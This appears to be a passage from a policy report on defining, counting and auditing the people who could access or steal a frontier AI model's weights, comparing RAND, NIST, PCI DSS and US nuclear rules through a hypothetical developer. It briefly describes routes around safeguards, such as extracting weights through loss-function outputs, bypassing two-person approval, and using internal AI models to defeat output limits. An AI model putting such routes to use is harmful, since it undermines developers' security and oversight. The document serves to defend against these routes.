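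The gap could be much larger at an AI company. Two developers might each have 40 researchers who open the weights in a typical week. If one approves all 200 of its researchers in advance so that nobody has to wait, and the other approves only the 40 who need access, they would report 200 and 40 approved people. The higher number reflects a real risk if the first developer's other 160 researchers can log in whenever they like, but it exaggerates their ability to act alone if they need a colleague's permission each time.

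Counting only current access can give too low a number if permissions are temporary. A report would be more informative if it gave both the number of people approved and the number who could open the weights on the day of the count without anyone else's permission.

### Checking the names against other records

An auditor can't compare the number 43 with a payroll, but can compare 43 names with it. Names and dates allow several such checks:

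| Record | Mismatch | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | On the access list, but no longer paid | A leaver the developer forgot to remove, or a contractor paid by another company |
| Badge records | Entered the server room, but not on the list | A visitor with an escort, or a door that admits too many people |
| Login records | Opened the weights, but not on the list | A shared account, or a permission nobody knew about |
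| Login records | On the list, but hasn't opened the weights for months | Someone who may no longer need access |

At Ana's company, the third check would find the operators. The log would contain entries from their shared login, which doesn't belong to anyone on the list. The auditor could then ask who knew the password.

These comparisons are useful because different departments usually keep the records. A developer that wanted to hide ten people would have to remove them from the access list and also alter the logs or badge records that showed them using the weights. People who have access but haven't used it wouldn't appear in those records, so the auditor would still have to test the permissions.

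An AI developer's payroll doesn't list its cloud provider's technicians. A rule in Part 37 might help. It lets a service company that holds its own license investigate and approve its employees. The license holder they visit must get written confirmation of the approval and keep it for three years after the employees no longer need access. If AI developers required similar confirmations from cloud providers, an auditor could count the authorized technicians by name. That count would replace part of Habryka's larger estimate for Anthropic with a record, but it would still omit technicians who could obtain the weights without authorization.

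### Privacy and secrecy

A list of people who can reach model weights would help a spy find someone to bribe or blackmail. Combined with badge and login records, it could also show who worked alone at night. Part 37 requires license holders to protect the access list itself from disclosure. NRC's *Miscellaneous Corrections* made this duty explicit in several paragraphs that had left out the list.

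Part 37 also restricts who may see personal information from background investigations. The license holder can disclose it to the person concerned, their representative, or people who need it to decide on access. NRC inspectors may also examine the records.

The HRP is much more intrusive. Participants have to report any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment, and any colleagues whose behavior might make them unreliable. An auditor counting people with weight access needs none of this. A name, an employer, the models concerned, and the dates access began and ended would be enough for most comparisons. The developer could keep medical and background files in a separate system that the auditor never opens.

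Replacing the names with code numbers would protect employees better, but the auditor couldn't match the list to the payroll without a key. A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to compare the records at the developer's office and take away only the totals and a description of any mismatches. A thief who broke into the auditor's computers then wouldn't find the full list.

Employees would have little choice about being on such a list. Under Part 37, they can withdraw their consent to a background investigation, but the license holder may then end their access.

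## One hypothetical developer counted under each definition

A hypothetical AI developer keeps its newest model's weights private. In total, 425 people might be able to take the weights or help somebody else take them, including 15 who work for its cloud provider. They fall into eight groups that don't overlap. The developer's other 600 employees have no account on the machines that hold the weights and can't enter the data center.

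| Group | People | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | Storage and key administrators who can copy the weights |
| B | 40 | Engineers who can read the weight files |
| C | 260 | Researchers who run their own code on machines that hold the weights |
| D | 30 | Administrators who can grant access |
| E | 25 | Security engineers who control the monitoring |
| F | 8 | Managers who can direct the guards or order a copy |
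| G | 15 | Cloud technicians with physical access to the machines |
| H | 35 | Engineers who can change the software that reads the weights |

The developer could truthfully report any of these numbers:

| What the developer counts | Groups | Sum | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can copy the weights as part of their job | A | 12 | 12 |
| People with permission to read the files | A, B | 12 + 40 | 52 |
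| Privileged users, on a narrow reading of NIST SP 800-53 | A, D, E | 12 + 30 + 25 | 67 |
| People who could steal the weights, on the nuclear test, if the researchers' code can't extract them | A, B, D to H | 12 + 40 + 30 + 25 + 8 + 15 + 35 | 165 |
| Privileged users on a broad reading of NIST, or people with accounts in a PCI-style environment | A to E, H | 12 + 40 + 260 + 30 + 25 + 35 | 402 |
| People who could steal the weights, on the nuclear test, if the researchers' code can extract them | A to H | 165 + 260 | 425 |

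The largest count is 35 times the smallest, although nobody has joined, left or gained a permission.

On a narrow reading of NIST's definition, the developer has 67 privileged users, all of whom manage keys, permissions or monitoring. The 40 engineers who open the weight files every day don't qualify, because reading a file isn't a security function. Counting file permissions instead gives 52 people, made up of those 40 engineers and 12 storage and key administrators. Only the administrators are on both lists. If the developer counted file permissions one year and used NIST's definition the next, 40 people would drop off the list and 55 others would join it. Someone who saw only the totals might think that 15 more people had gained access.

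On a broad reading, anyone who can do something on these machines that an ordinary employee can't is privileged, which adds the researchers and the software engineers and brings the count to 402. A review of user accounts under Securitm's *requirement 7*, a copy of part of PCI DSS, would cover the same people. It would leave out the cloud technicians, who get to the machines with a badge, and the managers, who only give orders, because neither group has accounts to review. But both groups could affect the weights' security, so counting everyone in PCI DSS scope would add these 23 people, for a total of 425.

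The total also depends on whether the developer counts people, accounts or jobs. If the storage, access and security staff each have a second account for their privileged work, as NIST recommends, the 402 people have 469 accounts. If the developer treats each group as one job, it counts eight jobs.

Under the nuclear rule in the eCFR, the security engineers and managers count automatically. The total is 165 if the cloud technicians could get something usable out of a machine, or 150 if hardware encryption would stop them.

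A vague promise can be consistent with nearly all of these numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one provider that plans to initially restrict access to a frontier model's weights to "essential personnel". The hypothetical developer could make the same promise and mean 12 people or 402, because all of them need their access for work.

### Passing and failing RAND's limit of 50

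Whether the developer meets RAND's limit of 50 people with direct access depends on how it counts its 12 storage and key administrators, even though their actual access is the same either way. If it counts them only toward the limit of 20 people who can copy the weights, the direct-access total is 40 engineers and the developer passes. If it counts them toward both limits, because anyone who can copy the weights can also read them, the total is 52 and the developer fails.

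Even the pass is generous, since RAND would let the 40 engineers work directly with the weights only on an isolated network.

The 260 researchers are a bigger problem. If the machines limit what the researchers' code can send out, all 260 count toward RAND's cap of 100. If the machines don't, the researchers effectively have direct access, and the total counted toward the cap of 50 is 300 or 312. To meet the cap of 100, the developer could limit output and move 160 researchers to approved functions, which would also reduce those researchers' ability to steal the weights.

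### Whether the researchers could extract the weights

Banning programs that copy the weight files wouldn't be enough to keep the researchers off the list. Researchers often use a loss function, a formula that scores how far a model's output is from what they wanted. RAND warns that an engineer who can run the model with any loss function and see the score can easily extract the weights. An auditor would have to check what the researchers' code can send out, even if the code never opens a weight file directly.

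With RAND's example quota of 1 GB a month, one researcher couldn't take a tenth of a 1,000 GB model in a year, so she wouldn't count on her own. But nine researchers together could take 108 GB in a year, and a hacker who controlled all 260 accounts could take 260 GB in a month. If the quota were 10 GB a month, each researcher could take more than a tenth of the model alone in a year. The developer should disclose the quota along with the count.

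The answer may also differ among the researchers. If 180 researchers use machines with a strict limit and 80 use an older cluster without one, the count is 165 + 80, or 245.

### The standards side by side

The five questions from the start show where the standards differ:

| Standard | Asset | Ability | Unit | Record | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's limits | A model's weights | Running code behind an output limit, working on an isolated network, or copying | People | An inventory of permissions, and logs | Nobody checks the count, but outside testers try to steal the weights |
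| NIST SP 800-53 | A system whose edges the organization draws | Security-relevant functions, in roles the organization chooses | Users, accounts or roles | Account lists and reviews, on the organization's schedule | An assessor, against blanks the organization filled in |
| PCI DSS | Card data, and whatever could affect its security | More than basic access, or the ability to affect the data's security | Mostly accounts, but people for remote copying | Account reviews every six months | An assessor, who also checks the boundary |
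| US nuclear job rule | A set quantity of weapons-usable material | Stealing it alone, with an unauthorized helper, or by directing or coercing others | Jobs, then authorized people | The security plan and the authorizations | The NRC, which decides which jobs qualify |
| US radioactive source rule | Large radioactive sources | Approved access without an escort | Named people | The current list, and old lists for three years | The license holder, then government inspectors |

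All of the definitions connect access to a person's work and rely on somebody keeping records, but none requires an organization to publish the total.

They differ most over ability. Twelve people can copy the weights. Adding every other group except the researchers raises the count by 153, and adding the researchers raises it by another 260. Counting jobs or accounts instead of people can change the total even more, since the same workforce has eight jobs or hundreds of accounts. A standard can specify the unit in one sentence, but somebody has to test whether the researchers' code could extract the weights.

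If each developer chose its own definition, nobody could compare the resulting counts. RAND observes that general security frameworks have moved toward letting organizations define their own requirements. It considers this reasonable when a company is mainly protecting its own finances, but a problem when a failure would harm the wider public, because organizations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires.

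### A combined definition

The definition below is for counting people with weight access. It combines PCI DSS's boundary that follows the data, the nuclear job rule's test of what people could do, and the radioactive source rule's list of names, and it replaces NIST's blanks with fixed values. No standards body has adopted or tested this proposal.

> A person counts if, at any time during the quarter, they could obtain at least a tenth of a covered model's weights within a year, give themselves or somebody else that ability, or order somebody to use it. They count whether or not they have permission.

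The developer would draw the boundary as PCI DSS does, around every copy of the weights and the systems that could affect their security. It would then consider everyone who runs or can change those systems, and list only those who can do at least one of the things in the definition.

The standard would fix the values that NIST would leave to each developer:

| Question | Fixed value |
|---|---|
| Which models? | Every model above a capability threshold in the standard, including retired models, unless the weights are public |
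| How much of a model? | A tenth, after converting compressed copies to their full-size equivalent |
| Whose staff? | The developer's, its contractors' and its cloud providers' |
| What about temporary access? | Count everyone who held it during the quarter, and report separately how many others may request it |
| What about shared accounts? | Count everyone who can log in |
| What about software? | List service accounts and AI agents separately, and count the people who could use them to take the weights |

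The guide *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* asks developers for the approximate number of employees and contractors at each level of access, including access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. If 70 employees not already counted could still open last year's model on an old server, the hypothetical developer's count would rise from 165 to 235.

The rule on whose staff to count has a precedent in payment card security. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Glossary* defines "personnel" to include part-time and temporary employees, contractors and consultants who could affect the security of card data. A developer using the same approach couldn't shorten its list by moving an engineer to a staffing agency.

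The developer would report four lines and put each person on the first one that fits:

| Line | Who goes on it | Groups | If the researchers' code can't extract the weights | If it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | People who can copy the weights as part of their job | A | 12 | 12 |
| Reading | Others who can open the files, reach them through the hardware, or extract them with code | B, G, and C if its code can | 55 | 315 |
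| Granting | Others who can give someone that ability by changing permissions, software, limits or monitoring | D, E, H | 90 | 90 |
| Directing | Others who can order any of this | F | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | | | **165** | **425** |

Four separate lines are more useful than a single total because they point to different remedies. A developer could reduce the number of people who can read the weights by building better interfaces, but that wouldn't reduce the number of administrators who can grant access. The lines would also fit into the report that the guide proposes, which separates people who can send a model questions, people who can retrain it and people who can access its weights. The four lines would subdivide the last group.

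The definition also needs a rule for people who work together. One solution to the ordering problem in the nuclear rule was to count both members of any pair who could steal the weights only by working together. Here, that would put all 260 researchers back on the list, because any of them could take the weights if a security engineer agreed to lift the output limit. A better, narrower rule would be that if a change needs two approvals, everyone who could give either one counts, but someone who would only benefit from the change doesn't. The security engineer would then count under the granting line, and the researcher would stay off the list until somebody lifted her limit.

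### Auditing the count

An auditor would first check where the weights are. The developer would provide a map of storage sites, backups and the routes that copies take, and the auditor would look for anything missing from it. The PCI Security Standards Council divides the work between business and assessor in the same way.

The auditor would then derive the list from the permission system instead of accepting a finished list from the developer. If the researchers' code can't extract the weights, the search would go like this:

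| Search | New people | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Whose accounts can open the files? | 52 | 52 |
| Who can change those permissions, or the software that opens the files? | 65 | 117 |
| Who can lift the limits or switch off the monitoring? | 25 | 142 |
| Who can reach the machines physically, or order a copy? | 23 | 165 |

The auditor would have to repeat the search until it turned up nobody new. For example, somebody at the help desk might be able to reset an administrator's password and then log in as her. If six people there could do this, the count would be 171. The permission system wouldn't show the managers or the cloud technicians, so the auditor would need the developer's approval rules and the data center's badge records to find them.

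Next, the auditor would match accounts to people. Because the 67 people in storage, access and security would each have a second account, the first three searches would find 209 accounts belonging to 142 people. The auditor would check those names against the payroll and contractors' staff lists, then report any accounts that didn't match. For example, a result of "165 people and nine unexplained accounts" would be more informative than 165 alone.

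For the cloud provider's staff, the developer could use an arrangement from PCI DSS, under which a service provider can either undergo its own yearly assessment and give customers the evidence, or take part in each customer's assessment. The PCI Security Standards Council expects a provider that relies on its own assessment to show that the assessment covered the services the customer uses, so a certificate covering only one data center would not help a developer whose weights were in another.

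Software can compare every account with every permission, so the auditor wouldn't need a sample for that. Interviews and manual tests take longer, so for those the auditor would draw a sample, following the same rules as a PCI DSS assessor. The auditor has to sample from a population that includes people who are not on the list, to check whether the developer left anyone out.

Suppose ten of the developer's other 600 employees could in fact reach the weights. An auditor who tested 60 of the 600 at random would have about a 35 percent chance of missing all ten. It would be better to sort the 600 by their permissions and test at least two people with each combination. If the ten all had the same unusual combination, the auditor would be certain to test someone who had it.

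The most important tests would check whether people the developer says can't gain access really can't, starting with the 260 researchers. Outside testers would log in with a researcher's permissions and try to take a tenth of a model. They could use a dummy file with the same size and protections, so that no real weights were taken. If they succeeded, everyone with those permissions would go on the list, and the auditor would search again for people who could grant those permissions.

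Testers should also check whether two-person approval works. RAND mentions several ways around it, including a button that forces a change through and access to the files outside the usual tools. If one of the 35 software engineers could use one of these, she could act alone.

Auditors wouldn't need to see the weights, but lists of permissions and security settings are sensitive too. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends that reviewers examine highly sensitive technical information in a "clean room", a closely controlled environment where their time and requests are limited and their sessions are monitored. As a precedent, it cites the rate-limited access that the testing organization Apollo Research had to the internal reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models.

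The developer should be able to correct mistakes before the auditor finishes, since someone who changed their name might be counted twice. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. The auditor could accept a record showing that two accounts belonged to one person, but not an argument that the person was too senior to count.

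### Regrouping staff to lower the number

Changing employees' titles without changing what they can do wouldn't reduce a developer's count, because the definition doesn't depend on job titles. Removing their access the day before the count wouldn't reduce it either, because the count covers the whole quarter.

Moving people between lines could still mislead a careless reader. Suppose the developer takes copying duties away from seven of its 12 storage and key administrators but lets them grant themselves the ability to copy. The copying line falls from 12 to 5 and the granting line rises from 90 to 97, so the total stays at 165. If the developer announced only that it had cut the number of people who copy the weights by more than half, the statement would be true but would omit that those seven can still give themselves the ability to copy. The developer should have to publish all the lines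 together or none of them.

Splitting up the model is a harder case because it would lower the count but also make theft more difficult. If each of the 40 engineers could read only a twentieth of the model, the reading line would fall from 55 to 15, leaving only the cloud technicians. The developer should still report the smallest number of engineers who could together take a tenth of the model, which here is two.

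Making counts comparable can also conflict with making them hard to manipulate. Brundage and colleagues want to leave auditors free to choose their own measurements and to protect audit criteria from gaming. But if every auditor defined access differently, nobody could compare two developers. The standard could fix who counts and let auditors choose the tests, without telling the developer in advance which accounts or shortcuts the auditors would try.

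### Disagreement about what is possible

Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the researchers' code could extract the weights. One might count 165 people and the other 425, a far larger difference than most staffing changes would cause. If testers tried to extract the weights and failed, the auditors could still disagree, because a better team might succeed.

The standard could reduce the disagreement by fixing the size of the testing team, the time it has and the access it starts with. A team with three days will find fewer routes than a team with three months, so two identical developers could get different counts. Using the same team at several developers would also help, although the team might overlook the same things at each one.

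The testers should also be able to use the developer's own AI models. The risk-reporting guide says that internal models can add to an insider's skills, and it calls for developers to provide the results of security tests in which a model has the same access as in normal use. A researcher who couldn't find a way past an output limit might find one with a model that was good at hacking. The count could therefore rise after the developer built a better model, even if no employee's permissions had changed.

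Some cases would remain in doubt. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* advises developers to state their uncertainty, with bounds where possible, because false precision is worse. The hypothetical developer could report "165, plus 260 whose status is disputed". This is less convenient than a single number, but a reader could still compare it with another developer's count, whether or not that count included disputed cases. If another developer reported 200 with none disputed, the reader would know that either developer could have more people with access.

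People who run code on the machines, or can touch them, should stay in the disputed figure until a test shows that they can't get the weights. This would give developers a reason to build output limits and let testers attack those limits. Applying the same presumption to everyone else would be unreasonable, because it would add the developer's other 600 employees and perhaps thousands of people at the cloud company, making the disputed figure too large to be useful.

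If a later test showed that the researchers could extract the weights, the developer shouldn't wait until the next quarter to correct the count. The guide recommends sending the regulator a full update within 14 days when new evidence seriously undermines a developer's argument that its internal use of a model is safe. Finding 260 more people who could take the weights would probably count as such evidence.

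### A low count with weak controls

A developer could have few people on its list and still protect its weights badly. An outside hacker could steal the weights without being on the list, and a developer that keeps poor records may report a low number because it hasn't found everyone who should be counted.

Better controls can matter more than a smaller group. On Nevo's assumptions, a developer with 20 people and no further protection has a 33 percent chance of a leak. Now suppose another developer has 165 people, but its controls stop 19 out of every 20 attempts. Each person's chance of succeeding falls from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, and the chance of at least one leak is:

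1 − 0.999^165 ≈ 15 percent

The second developer has more than eight times as many people with access but less than half the risk. The figures are invented, and real controls might fail for everyone at once, but the example shows why ranking developers by headcount alone could put the safer one last.

RAND warns that extra security against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. Cutting the list from 165 people to 20 wouldn't help much if a hacker could get into the storage through unpatched software. Brundage and colleagues describe the similar mistake of examining one part of a system and treating the result as a judgment on the whole organization.

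The guide to risk reporting separates an insider's means, motive and opportunity. A count of people with access describes only part of the opportunity. Readers can't tell from the count how likely those people are to betray the developer, or whether anyone would stop them.

The count should therefore appear with the results of the tests on the controls, not just a description of the controls. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave a provider 0 percent for proof that its containment measures would be sufficient, although the provider had described measures such as "extreme isolation of weight storage". A developer could report how much of the dummy file the testers took, how long they tried, and whether monitoring detected them.

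Testers could also switch off one layer of protection at a time. At its third security level, RAND wants two independent layers, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely, and it treats the failure of either one in a test as a failure of the whole system. If the hypothetical developer's output limit stopped the researchers only while the monitoring was running, the 25 security engineers who control the monitoring could make the limit ineffective for all 260 researchers by turning the monitoring off. The count would still be 165, but the test result would show readers that the output limit depended on those 25 engineers.
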